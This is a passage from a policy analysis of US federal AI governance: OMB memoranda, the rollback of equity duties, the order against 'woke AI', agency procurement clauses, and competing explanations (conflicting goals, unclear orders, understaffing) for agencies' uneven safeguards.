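Agencies could also measure how much a tool's output influences decisions. They could have officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the output, then compare those decisions with the ones made using the tool. If the decisions differ a lot, the tool is influencing outcomes, whatever the written procedure is. This is a better check than counting how often officials depart from the output, because a low count may mean that they follow the tool blindly or that the tool is good. For a tool that filters or ranks, staff could read a sample of what it put at the bottom. The FBI specialist's 2019 email shows that the bureau was able to do something like this on a very small scale.

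It also matters whether an agency keeps the safeguards after it removes a system's high-impact label. The Department of Energy answered the safeguard questions for its Los Alamos tool even though it did not consider the tool high-impact. If an agency keeps testing and monitoring a reclassified system, the public loses little. If it stops both and has no sample showing that its officials decide independently, the public has to take its word that they do.

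By that standard, the Copilot changes need only a sentence of explanation, while the FBI's tip-sorting tool needs much more. The Justice Department would have to show what happens to tips with low scores, whether some social media posts still go unread, and how many serious threats the algorithm ranked too low. When FedScoop requested the FBI's records, the bureau withheld much of this information, including a section on scores, and declined to answer questions. The bureau may have good reasons to keep the details from people who want to evade detection, but an inspector general could see them without publishing them, as the SBA's did with the fraud pilot.

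## What happened to the equity goal when administrations changed?

OMB removed the word "equity" from its main AI policy in April 2025, less than three months after President Trump returned to office. It kept a narrower duty for agencies to address unlawful discrimination, partly because Congress had required in 2020 that the policy cover discrimination. In July 2025 the president told agencies to buy only language models that do not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

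### How equity became a duty

In the AI in Government Act, Congress asked OMB for best practices for addressing discrimination but did not tell agencies to follow them, so the provision had little effect until OMB wrote a memorandum. OMB missed its 2021 deadline. In December 2022 Congress repeated the instruction and told OMB to draw on EO 13960, President Trump's 2020 order. That order's nine principles cover respect for civil rights but do not mention equity, according to Friedler and her co-author Andrew Selbst, a law professor.

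The equity goal came from President Biden's White House. In October 2022, its science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper that set out five principles, including protection from algorithmic discrimination. Friedler co-wrote it. In February 2023, EO 14091 defined "equity" and "algorithmic discrimination" for the whole government.

President Biden's EO 14110 gave these ideas force within agencies by ordering OMB to write minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, including "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination". A disparate impact arises when a rule that treats everyone the same on paper harms one protected group more than others without a good enough justification, even if nobody intends the harm.

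OMB carried out this instruction in M-24-10. Before using AI that it classed as rights-impacting, an agency had to record whether the data included information about protected classes. It was also supposed to check whether the model could use other attributes as proxies for those classes, such as postal code for race. It then had to test the system in realistic conditions for significant differences between demographic groups in accuracy and other measures of performance.

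Under President Biden, OMB told agencies to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, "or that decrease equity". But even then, the strictest part of the equity policy enforced existing law. Agencies had to stop using AI if they could not fix the problem only when that problem was unlawful discrimination.

### The two memoranda, clause by clause

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked EO 14110 and EO 14091. Three days later he gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10, and OMB took 70. In the meantime, M-24-10 still required agencies to reduce disparities that decreased equity, even though Trump had revoked EO 14091, which defined the term.

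| What M-24-10 asked of agencies | What M-25-21 asks | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Record whether the data include information about protected classes | The same, "when applicable" | Kept |
| Assess whether the model could use other attributes as proxies for a protected class | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Test for significant performance gaps between demographic groups | General testing before deployment | Dropped |
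| Reduce disparities that lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decrease equity | Describe planned measures against expected harms, "such as unlawful discrimination" | Narrowed |
| Stop using the AI for decisions if the risk of unlawful discrimination remains too high | Stop using high-impact AI if proper risk mitigation is not possible | Made general |
| Monitor specifically for discrimination against protected classes | Monitor, where feasible, for adverse effects, including possible violations of civil rights law | Made general |
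| Consult affected communities, including underserved ones | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Weakened |

OMB also edited the definitions in 2025, removing "equity" from its 2024 list of things that AI could put at risk but keeping "fairness". It changed "equitable access" to education, housing and credit to "access". It also removed education uses, including detecting cheating, influencing admissions and predicting students' progress, from the list of uses that agencies must presume to be risky. Some decisions about student aid may still fall under the entry for benefits and loans.

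The most important of these edits may be the one to the wording on discrimination. M-24-10 warned of AI outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect", which OMB changed in M-25-21 to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". The old wording clearly covered a system that harms one group more than another without using race or sex as an input. Under the new wording, an official could conclude that such a system is not a concern.

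### Tidying or a change of policy?

Some of the cuts may have been simple editing. Friedler and Selbst count about 14,700 words in M-24-10 and 9,700 in M-25-21. OMB merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories, which made some of the older text redundant, including a second rule on monitoring.

They still conclude that OMB probably meant to weaken the protections. The words "equity" and "bias" disappeared, and the remaining text treats discrimination as a problem only where it is already illegal. They also argue that a duty to apply "appropriate mitigations" is vague enough for an official to do very little and call it appropriate. Friedler helped write the Biden policy, so she is not a neutral reader. But the change to "discriminatory effect" supports her reading, because the new phrase is one word longer than the original, so OMB cannot have changed it to shorten the text.

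Later in April 2025, President Trump further narrowed the remaining duty without changing M-25-21. In EO 14281, he declared that the disparate impact doctrine "violates our Constitution". An official who follows that view could read "unlawful discrimination" in M-25-21 as covering little more than intentional discrimination.

Friedler and Selbst respond that the order misstates current law. They add that disparate impact matters far more than intentional discrimination when an algorithm makes the decision. A model that learns from past decisions can reproduce their unequal treatment even if nobody intends it.

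### Did agencies do the equity assessments?

Agencies had little time to carry out the 2024 equity practices, which came due only seven weeks before President Biden left office.

There is little public evidence of what agencies did before OMB replaced M-24-10. OMB required agencies to document their assessments and be ready to report them, but did not require them to publish the assessments. It said only that agencies "should" disclose their records when they could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination.

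The best public record is the 2024 inventory, in which agencies had to report the risks they had identified and what they had done about them. Veterans Affairs gave more detail there than it did a year later, but readers cannot tell from a description of safeguards whether the department compared a model's accuracy for different groups of veterans. So outsiders cannot say how many agencies made that comparison, or whether any of them changed a system because of it.

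### The unbiased AI principles

President Trump gave his own account of bias in EO 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He called DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that developers build into AI. He said DEI in AI includes distorting facts about race or sex, changing how often people of each race or sex appear in outputs, using concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, and discriminating on the basis of race or sex.

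The order gives three examples without naming the products. One AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

Two of these examples involve images, but the binding part of the order covers only large language models. OMB later told agencies to apply its guidance to image and voice tools where practicable.

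The president named the order's two principles "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A truth-seeking model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The neutrality principle gives vendors a lot of flexibility. The president told OMB to let them comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A model with a built-in viewpoint could therefore qualify if users can easily find out about that viewpoint. He also told OMB to allow for technical limits and avoid being too prescriptive.

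The penalty for breaking the rule is harsher. Each new contract must require the vendor to pay for removing the model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor still hasn't complied after a reasonable time to fix the problem.

On December 11, 2025, OMB issued M-26-04, which implements the order but softens it in places. The guidance repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It also doesn't mention removal costs, though the order still requires agencies to put them in contracts. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the guidance relatively limited and notes that it bans no particular model and mainly requires vendors to give agencies information.

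Agencies had to include the principles in any new request to buy a language model after December 11. By March 11, 2026, they also had to update their purchasing policies and include a way for staff to report outputs that break the principles.

An agency can ask for more than the basic documents if the planned use calls for it, for example when the public will use the model. It may request system prompts, details of what the model's filters block, any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign regulator, and the results of tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. In such a test, a tester might ask for an essay on each side of a dispute and compare the two.

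### What agencies have done since

The Energy Department put OMB's requirements into an acquisition letter on May 8, 2026, eight weeks after the deadline. The letter is narrower than OMB's rule, M-26-04, which covers any language model an agency buys, including models inside other software. The letter applies only where AI is "a predominant function" of what the department is buying. It also excludes the department's management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of its national laboratories. The department said further guidance on those contracts would follow.

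The letter also restores some of what M-25-21 dropped. Under the department's contract clause, vendors must test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", check their compliance every year and fix problems at their own cost, or the department can withhold payment. Before asking for bids, the department must assess the effects on civil rights and decide what bias testing it needs. The letter even refers to the government's obligation to serve all citizens "equitably".

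OMB removed demographic testing from the rules for high-impact AI, but the Energy Department has brought it back in a letter that carries out an order against "woke AI". The letter's clause does not mention DEI. It also omits the vendor's duty to pay removal costs, which the president told agencies to include.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development also put the principles into its instruction 26-02 on buying AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, proposed stricter terms in a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause restores the reference to "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of a dogma. It would let the government run its own automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" without showing vendors its methods, and would require vendors to pay removal costs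 if GSA ended a contract over neutrality.

Under the draft clause, vendors would only have to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles, which is less than the Energy Department requires. GSA postponed the clause once after companies asked for more time. In May 2026, GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) reported that GSA's notice of its June contract update did not list the clause, though GSA had not said it was dropping or postponing the clause.

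A vendor could therefore face different versions of the same principle from one agency to the next. The Energy Department would expect it to find and correct demographic bias. Under GSA's draft, the same vendor might worry that a correction would count as favoring equity. Some of this variation results from the president's instruction to OMB to avoid being too prescriptive.

### The screening tools at Health and Human Services

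Agencies also use AI to enforce the president's orders against diversity programs. The Administration for Children and Families, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, listed two such tools in its 2025 inventory. FedScoop reported that they identify job descriptions and grants that conflict with those orders. Two other parts of the department, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services and the Health Resources and Services Administration, also listed AI that checks compliance with executive orders or other administration policies.

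OMB seems to welcome this kind of use. Ueland, its deputy director for management, suggested in April 2026 that AI could review policy documents to keep the government's work in line with "presidential direction and presidential intent".

EO 14319 does not prohibit the two tools. Its neutrality principle restricts judgments that a developer builds into a model without the user's knowledge, but an official who tells a model to look for diversity programs has asked for that judgment.

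The safeguards for high-impact AI are more relevant, because a wrong flag could cause an organization to lose its grant or an employee to lose a job. The department could reasonably argue that these safeguards do not apply if staff read each flagged grant in full and decide for themselves. It labeled very few of its AI uses high-impact in 2025, so the tools may well operate without the testing required for high-impact AI.

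Staff could check how often the tools are wrong by judging a sample of grants without seeing the flags. Errors seem likely because, for example, a study of why asthma is more common in one ethnic group could share a lot of vocabulary with a diversity program.

### The case for equity duties and the case against

In March 2025, a month before OMB replaced M-24-10, a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union asked the administration to keep the memo's safeguards. The coalition based its case on law and on President Trump's own record (ACLU, 2025). Congress had told OMB to deal with discrimination against protected classes. In his first term, Trump had told agencies to use AI while protecting "privacy, civil rights, civil liberties, and American values", and OMB had then told them to consider how AI might affect discrimination.

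The argument from the statute is stronger than the argument from the first term. Congress wrote the statutory provision specifically for the government's own AI, while OMB's first-term instruction on discrimination was in M-21-06, which covers how agencies regulate private AI.

Supporters of equity duties also argue that automated systems can do serious harm without anyone intending it. Friedler and Selbst cite a 2016 ProPublica investigation that found racial bias in the errors of a tool that scored criminal defendants before trial. A rule against intentional discrimination would do little about such a tool, but an agency that compared error rates between groups could find the problem.

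President Trump argues that equity work makes AI less reliable. In EO 14319 he wrote that DEI "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes". When he signed the order he said, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The president's argument does not work against M-24-10's rule that agencies test whether a model is less accurate for some groups than for others. A model that is wrong more often about one group is less truthful about that group, so supporters of truth-seeking AI should want the same test. The argument is stronger against the duty to reduce disparities that "decrease equity", because a model could be equally accurate for everyone and still fail that standard. An agency might then have to make the model less accurate to comply.

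The order's examples are also fair criticisms of the products involved, but they reflect choices by AI companies, not by any agency following M-24-10.

The administration also complained that rules of this kind slow adoption. That is plausible, since the tests take staff and time, but EO 14319 added to the work. Felt and Pan (2026), in *Governance of AI*, list M-26-04 among the policies that can slow agencies down and create uncertainty for them and their vendors. Determining how much the equity duties burdened agencies and what they achieved would require a list of the systems that agencies delayed or corrected because of them, which OMB never required agencies to publish.

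### Which duties outlast a president

| Duty | Where it comes from | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| OMB must address discriminatory impact and bias in its AI memorandum | AI in Government Act | Survived, in narrower words |
| Agencies must not discriminate unlawfully | The Constitution and civil rights statutes | Survives, though the president disputes how far it reaches |
| Agencies should follow the nine principles of EO 13960 | An order that Congress later wrote into the 2022 Act | Survived two changes of president |
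| Agencies must reduce disparities that decrease equity | M-24-10, under EO 14110 | Ended in April 2025 |
| Agencies must buy only neutral language models | EO 14319 and M-26-04 | In force; a president can revoke the order, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it |

The 2020 Act required OMB to address discrimination but did not dictate what it had to say. Friedler and Selbst argue that OMB could not have dropped civil rights from M-25-21 entirely, because the Act and EO 13960 both require it to address them. But Congress asked for best practices on "any discriminatory impact or bias", and OMB required agencies to deal with "unlawful discrimination". A member of Congress could reasonably object that this covers only part of what the Act asks for.

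Civil rights statutes give stronger protection because they bind agencies directly. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and EO 14281 cannot repeal that. The president can still decide how hard the executive branch looks for violations, which matters a great deal when the evidence is inside an agency's own software.

An executive order can last longer if Congress adopts it. President Trump issued EO 13960 in the last weeks of his first term. President Biden could have revoked it but kept it, and in 2022 Congress told OMB to draw on its principles. Congress never referred to President Biden's equity orders in a law on government AI, so President Trump could revoke them on his own.

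A later president could also revoke EO 14319 and let M-26-04 lapse. But agencies are writing the order's principles into contracts, and the neutrality clauses would stay in signed contracts until the agencies amended them or the contracts ran out.

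## Do conflicting goals explain the record, or do too few staff and unclear orders?

No single explanation covers the whole record. Conflicting goals best explain why agencies named officials and published plans, which outsiders can count, but fell behind on testing and monitoring, which outsiders can hardly see. Short staffing better explains why many small agencies published nothing, and unclear orders better explain why offices gave similar AI systems different risk labels. Conflicting goals and short staffing would lead to nearly the same failures in the safeguards on high-impact AI, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart using public data.

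### What each explanation predicts

If conflicting goals explain the record, officials understand their orders and have enough staff, but they assign those staff to the work that earns the most credit. If unclear orders explain it, officials are willing to comply but cannot tell what counts as compliance. If understaffing explains it, officials know what to do but lack the time or skill to do it.

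| | Conflicting goals | Unclear orders | Too few staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that slip | Those that are hard to measure and slow down something easy to measure | Those with vague wording or scope | Those that take the most work or skill |
| Agencies that do worst | Those under the most pressure to deploy | No clear pattern by size or mission | Small agencies and those that lost staff |
| Mistakes in labeling risky systems | Mostly toward fewer safeguards | In both directions | Systems that nobody reviewed |
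| What would help | An outside check, or less credit for speed | Clearer rules | Money and people |

### A model of competing duties

Economists have a standard account of what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's duties. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argued that rewarding one duty draws effort away from the others, and they used this to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could reward results. If schools pay teachers by their students' test scores, for example, teachers may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss.

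A small version of the model can describe an agency's AI office. Suppose its staff will work 100 days a quarter without any special reward. They spend d days launching AI systems and s days on safeguards, such as testing and monitoring. Working more than 100 days is a burden, and each extra day adds more to it than the last. The total burden is (d + s − 100)² / 20. As in the original model, it depends on the total number of days worked, not on how staff divide them.

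Suppose also that the public's benefit is √(d × s). It is zero if the office neglects either job completely, and for a given number of days it is highest when the office splits them evenly between the two jobs. With no reward for either job, the staff do not mind how they divide their time, so they follow instructions and spend 50 days on each, which gives a benefit of 50.

The White House now gives the office one point of credit for each day spent on launches, which are easy to count, and none for safeguards, which it cannot see. The staff therefore try to maximize d − (d + s − 100)² / 20. Moving a day from safeguards to launches earns a point without changing the total days worked, so they move every day and s falls to zero. They then add launch days until the burden of one more equals the point it earns, which happens when (d − 100) / 10 = 1, so d = 110. The office now works 10 percent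 more days than before, and the public's benefit has dropped to zero.

In the original example, a client can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's care and courtesy. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the unmeasured work is essential, the best contract in this setting does not reward punctuality.

Few offices abandon safeguards completely, because staff take some pride in the work and a tenth launch impresses fewer people than the first. In a less extreme version of the model, staff have a fixed number of days, and the credit from each job rises with the square root of the days spent on it. Their total credit is a√d + b√s, where d is days spent on launches, s is days spent on safeguards, and a and b set how much credit each job earns. Staff earn the most credit when one more day would add the same amount in either job, so a/√d = b/√s and s/d = (b/a)². If safeguards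 earn a third as much credit as launches for the same number of days, staff spend one day on safeguards for every nine on launches.

| Days available | Credit for safeguards, compared with launches | Days on launches | Days on safeguards | Public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Equal | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | One third | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 60 | Equal | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | One third | 54 | 6 | 18 |

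Here, unequal credit and a 40 percent staff cut each lower the benefit from 50 to 30, so an outsider who saw only the poor results could not tell which had happened. The outsider could tell from how staff divided their work, because a staff cut reduces work on both safeguards and launches, while unequal credit shifts work from safeguards to launches.

That test is weaker if safeguards take a minimum amount of time. Suppose one impact assessment with an independent review takes eight days. If a staff cut reduces an office's time for safeguards from ten days to six, the office can no longer finish even one assessment. If its launches continue, it looks just like an office that does not care about safeguards.

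Overseers can also use rules instead of rewards, and Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers rely on restrictions most when they cannot measure the work. OMB's rule that agencies must stop any high-impact use that lacks safeguards is one such restriction. Suppose each system takes five days to launch and five to safeguard, so an office with 100 days can launch ten systems. If an official can remove the high-impact label with a one-day memo, the office can launch 16 systems with no safeguards. How well the rule works therefore depends on how well overseers check decisions to remove the label.

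Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure ones to another, so that neither set crowds out the other. OMB instead made each chief AI officer responsible for both promoting AI and managing its risks.

### Does the model fit federal agencies?

Federal officials are not paid per launch. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, adapted the model to government, where Congress can hold unpleasant hearings or cut a budget and the president can remove political appointees. These tools are less precise than bonuses, and using them takes up the overseers' own time. Biber still expected agencies to underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with goals that are easy to measure.

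An agency has its own reasons to carry out a duty that helps with its main job. Economists call such a duty a complement. Checking the accuracy of a diagnostic tool, for example, helps a hospital treat patients. A duty that only slows the main job is a substitute, and an agency has little reason to do more of it than overseers can see.

Biber reasons that overseers can't be sure an agency shares their aims, so they judge it by what they can measure. This gives the agency a reason to favor measurable work, even if it shares their aims and its officials are neither lazy nor captured. His main example is the Forest Service. Congress told it to provide timber, recreation and wildlife habitat, and some observers accused it of putting timber first.

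AI safeguards seem harder to measure than AI launches. OMB can count inventory entries and chatbot accounts. But officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). GAO found in a separate March 2026 report that OMB's guidance had no performance measures for privacy risks from AI.

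The privacy report also describes a direct conflict between goals. A panel of 12 experts told GAO that removing sensitive data from an AI system protects people but can make the system noticeably worse, especially in health and finance, where useful predictions depend on such data. GAO judged that OMB's guidance only partly addressed this trade-off. Of the ten challenges GAO thought OMB could reasonably address, the guidance fully addressed two and partly addressed eight. OMB did not comment on the draft report.

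Two cases in GAO's purchasing report offer stronger evidence, because officials explained their choices. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. A new contract would have taken too long for FEMA to meet its deadlines, so the agency used an existing one. Officials said this limited the terms they could set, and that they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. By February 2026, the Department of Homeland Security had reported that the tool was retired.

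The other case is Maven, a Defense Department program that uses AI to find potential targets in images. Officials said the department first funded it without well-defined requirements to get the technology as quickly as possible. They later found that they could not hold vendors to account for their weekly deliveries, and they are adding performance measures before awarding follow-on contracts. The lack of clear requirements eventually hurt the effort to get the technology quickly, which gave officials a reason to fix the problem.

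These are two of 13 purchases in the report, and GAO did not choose the 13 to represent all federal AI, so they show that the trade-off happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

Some evidence points the other way. Brookings interviewed 11 current and former employees of eight agencies and described a risk-averse culture in which even talented technologists may fall back on conventional methods unless a supervisor gives them room to experiment. OPM's chief information officer made a similar complaint about hiring tools. These officials apparently think they would be blamed more for a mistake than they would be credited for a launch.

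The model can fit this by changing the values of a and b. But an explanation that fits both too much caution and too little explains nothing unless someone can say in advance whether speed or caution will earn credit. At most, the evidence supports the claim that speed often earns credit among an agency's top leaders, while caution often does among staff who would take the blame. If so, agencies could be slow to adopt harmless tools and still cut corners on the projects their leaders want most.

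### When orders are unclear

The political scientist Matland argued in 1995 that how officials carry out a policy depends on how ambiguous it is and how much conflict it causes. By conflict he meant disagreement between the people involved, not two duties competing for the same staff time. The examples below, one for each of his four types, are a rough fit.

| Type | Conflict | Ambiguity | What mostly decides the outcome | AI duty that seems to fit |
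|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources | Naming a chief AI officer |
| Political | High | Low | Power | Stopping high-impact systems that lack safeguards |
| Experimental | Low | High | Local conditions | Deciding which research projects belong in an inventory |
| Symbolic | High | High | The strength of local supporters | Reducing disparities that "decrease equity" |

The administrative and experimental rows match the record well. All 24 of the largest agencies named a chief AI officer on time. NASA's AI inventory grew from 18 entries to 425 as the rules on research changed, although NASA said its use of AI had hardly changed.

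The symbolic row may help explain why the Energy Department's letter carrying out the order against "woke AI" included an instruction to vendors to test for demographic bias. When an order is both vague and disputed, its effect depends a lot on who writes each agency's version. This is only a guess, because the department has not explained the wording.

A duty can also move from one row to another. The order is ambiguous about which systems are high-impact, because officials have to judge how much a system's output matters. Once an agency has applied the label, the order is fairly clear that testing must come before deployment. ICE had applied the label to Mobile Fortify and still had not finished testing the app eight months after deploying it, which unclear wording cannot explain.

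### How many people do agencies have for this?

In 2023, Lawrence and colleagues made the best-known version of the staffing argument, that agencies lack the expertise, committed leadership and people to plan for AI. As evidence that the problem is old, they cited a study by Bolton, Potter and Thrower of 22,000 regulations under review at OMB, which found that vacant leadership posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads held back the president's own priorities. They also cited an estimate that fewer than 2 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while about 60 percent went into industry.

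Data on chief AI officers give some support to the staffing explanation. Wang and colleagues could identify 80 of these officers in October 2024, and 89 percent already held another major post, most often chief information officer (29 percent) or chief data officer (15 percent). Only one agency hired someone from outside government. Forty-five of the 80 had documented experience in technology outside government, and only a minority of those 45 appeared to have worked mainly on AI.

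A second job can sometimes help an agency's AI official. A chief information officer already controls budgets and can refuse to connect a system to the agency's network, while a newcomer with only the AI title might have no such power. But a second job also leaves less attention for AI, and the model predicts that officials will ration their attention.

Only about a third of agencies requested funds for AI in their budgets for fiscal year 2025. Excluding the Defense Department, which asked for $435 million for its much larger AI and data office, they requested an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office. Brookings reports that federal technical specialists earn from about $100,000 to just under $190,000, so $270,000 would pay for one or two people. They would be responsible for reviewing every high-impact system in the agency, unless other offices lent staff.

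Agencies named barriers to responsible AI in 28 of the 42 compliance plans published by October 2024, most often a lack of resources, expertise and technical infrastructure. These statements are weak evidence on their own, because an agency has a reason to blame its budget instead of its priorities.

In GAO's interviews on purchasing, officials at all five agencies it examined (Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration) said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. Officials buying a system to help with veterans' benefit claims struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor. Officials buying a tool to detect cyberattacks said the shortage delayed their work.

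Job advertisements give a rough measure of how federal AI hiring has changed. Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016, of which a little over 1,600 explicitly mentioned AI. There were no AI listings in 2016, 184 in 2021 and 318 in 2024, when the Biden administration was recruiting AI specialists. From the start of 2025 to March 10, 2026, agencies advertised 160 full-time jobs that required AI expertise, or about 11 a month, down from about 26 a month in 2024. The drop may be smaller than this suggests, because the newer figure covers only full-time jobs.

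Brookings could not tell how many of the AI specialists left. At least a quarter of the AI job listings date from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired were still on probation when the administration began to cut staff in early 2025. Agencies can dismiss people more easily during probation, which can last up to three years. The administration also closed 18F, a government technology team, and cut the US Digital Service.

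### One mandate across many agencies

If every agency is under the same order, differences between them must come from something else. In 2024, each of the largest agencies published a compliance plan or a statement that it used no covered AI. Only six of the next 11 largest did, along with just 25 smaller agencies.

Conflicting goals cannot explain the gap. A small commission with no AI gains nothing by not posting a short statement that says so. Short staffing explains the gap better, though not perfectly, since the statement takes little work. Small commissions may have lacked an official who knew about the duty. OMB and the White House probably also watched the large agencies more closely.

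Workload alone does not explain the record on safeguards. Veterans Affairs had the most high-impact systems, yet by the April 2026 deadline it gave full safeguard answers for 90 deployed systems, while the Energy Department had two and relabeled both. Veterans Affairs is a huge department and may have had more people available. But it also runs hospitals, where testing a tool protects patients and so serves the main mission, which makes testing a complement in Biber's terms.

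At ICE, testing a face-matching app does much less for the main mission, at least as its leaders would measure success. The agency can record how many people it detains, but a wrong match may never appear in any statistic. This fits the conflicting-goals explanation, although ICE has not said why it deployed the app before testing was complete.

Unclear orders better explain which tools received which label. According to Brookings, two parts of Homeland Security applied the same definition differently. ICE labeled tools not high-impact when it judged that their output was not the principal basis for a decision. CBP labeled such tools high-impact, while noting that their output was not the only basis. CBP's reading seems closer to OMB's wording, "a principal basis".

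Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether federal prisoners will commit new crimes. Only one labeled it high-impact. Officials have used PATTERN to help determine who is eligible for early release. OMB's label applies to how a tool is used, not to the software itself, so both offices could be right if they use the scores differently. The inventory does not give enough detail to check.

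Confusion alone should lead agencies to label too many systems as risky as well as too few, and some agencies did treat harmless tools as risky. But Brookings' comparison of the 2024 and 2025 inventories found that 32 systems lost a risk label and eight gained one. Part of this imbalance is innocent, because the earlier memorandum covered more systems, so agencies probably had more labels to remove than to add. But labels also create work, which gives a confused official a reason to remove them rather than add them, and the four-to-one ratio is about what a mixture of confusion and self-interest would produce.

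### One agency under several mandates

Comparing the same agency at different times holds its size and culture roughly constant. OMB is the clearest case. Congress ordered it in 2020 to write a memorandum on AI, and OMB finished more than three years later, within about five months of President Biden's executive order.

The statute named OMB and set a date, so the order was clear. OMB had appointed an AI director, but as far as the public record shows, its staff did not grow enough to explain a change of that size. The delay also did not favor one AI goal over another, since the memorandum was supposed to both remove barriers to AI and manage its risks. The obvious difference is that the sitting president wanted the memorandum, and OMB gave AI higher priority among its many other tasks.

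That conflict is broader than speed against safety. It also fits other early failures, such as OPM not creating a job classification for AI specialists, which would have helped agencies adopt AI. Efforts to promote AI and to protect people from its harms both suffered in those years because agencies got little credit for either.

The largest agencies changed almost as sharply. Only 5 of the 19 that owed a plan for regulating AI had published one by late 2022, while all 24 published compliance plans in 2024. Technical hiring cannot account for much of this, because federal AI job listings rose by only 134 a year between 2021 and 2024, and writing a compliance plan takes more administrators than engineers. Clearer orders may account for more. In 2021 nobody had published a list of the agencies that owed a plan, while in 2024 every agency knew that it had to publish something. But public and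 presidential attention grew over the same period, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of clearer orders.

GAO's report on AI purchasing has clearer evidence of what agencies do when a task is not required. In 2025 OMB said agencies should use a common online repository to share what they learn from buying AI. Officials at Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration told GAO they did not systematically record such lessons because their agencies' policies did not require it.

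Failing to record lessons from AI purchases made it harder for other staff to use them. In January 2023 Veterans Affairs gave up on SoKat, a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the expense. Officials did not write down what they had learned, although the department had several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing storm damage had trouble telling types of homes apart. They told the vendor but left no record for colleagues elsewhere who might use the same contract.

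The lack of a firm instruction explains the gap better than short staffing or conflicting goals do, because writing a few pages after a failed purchase takes little time and barely slows the next launch. All four agencies agreed to change their policies, and Homeland Security planned to do so by July 2026. If their staff then submit useful records, the lack of a firm instruction was the problem, but if they submit only a sentence or two to satisfy the policy, the cause lies elsewhere.

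### Before and after the staff cuts

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, made the most direct statement about the 2025 cuts. At a conference in October 2026, he called keeping a person in the loop for AI tasks "untenable" and said "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back to staff.

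He said the agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role, and that an agency should let them run without a person only if it has a strong risk framework, has analyzed its networks and monitors them continuously. These safeguards are a serious substitute for some kinds of human review, since software can watch network traffic more closely than a tired analyst, but they would do less for a person whose benefits an AI system had wrongly refused.

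Rojas's remark was one official's opinion, given at a conference. He did not say that his department had dropped human oversight from a high-impact system, and M-25-21 does not require a person to supervise ordinary IT tools. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to CBP's chief information officer, supported keeping people in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun.

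President Trump's order on staff cuts exempted immigration enforcement from its limit of one hire for every four departures, so CBP was under less staffing pressure than the Agriculture Department. That fits the staffing explanation. But the exemption also covered ICE's enforcement work, and ICE still deployed Mobile Fortify before the testing was done. The specialists who test software and review privacy may not have counted as enforcement staff, so an agency could have been short of them even while it was hiring officers.

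A real before-and-after test would count how many systems had trained reviewers and completed tests in late 2024 and again in 2026. No agency has published such a count. The available comparisons give a mixed picture:

- The eight agencies that had expected to finish overdue work for GAO by the end of January 2025 missed that date before the layoffs began. The cuts therefore cannot be the original cause, although they may have prevented a late recovery.
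- Veterans Affairs completed its safeguard answers in 2026, after the cuts. It had published more about how it managed risks in 2024, before them.
- The Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. No published figure shows how many it had filled before the cuts.

The cuts also coincided with the change in AI policy, so any later drop in safeguards could come from fewer staff, looser rules or new priorities.

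Fewer staff can also change what an agency wants. If an office has lost a third of its people, a tool that does their work becomes more valuable, and each day staff spend checking the tool becomes harder to spare. In the model, a cut would reduce the number of staff days and raise the credit for launches. Rojas's comments describe both effects. Brookings suggests an opposite effect as well, since employees who connect AI with layoffs may be more reluctant to adopt it.

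### Why the explanations overlap

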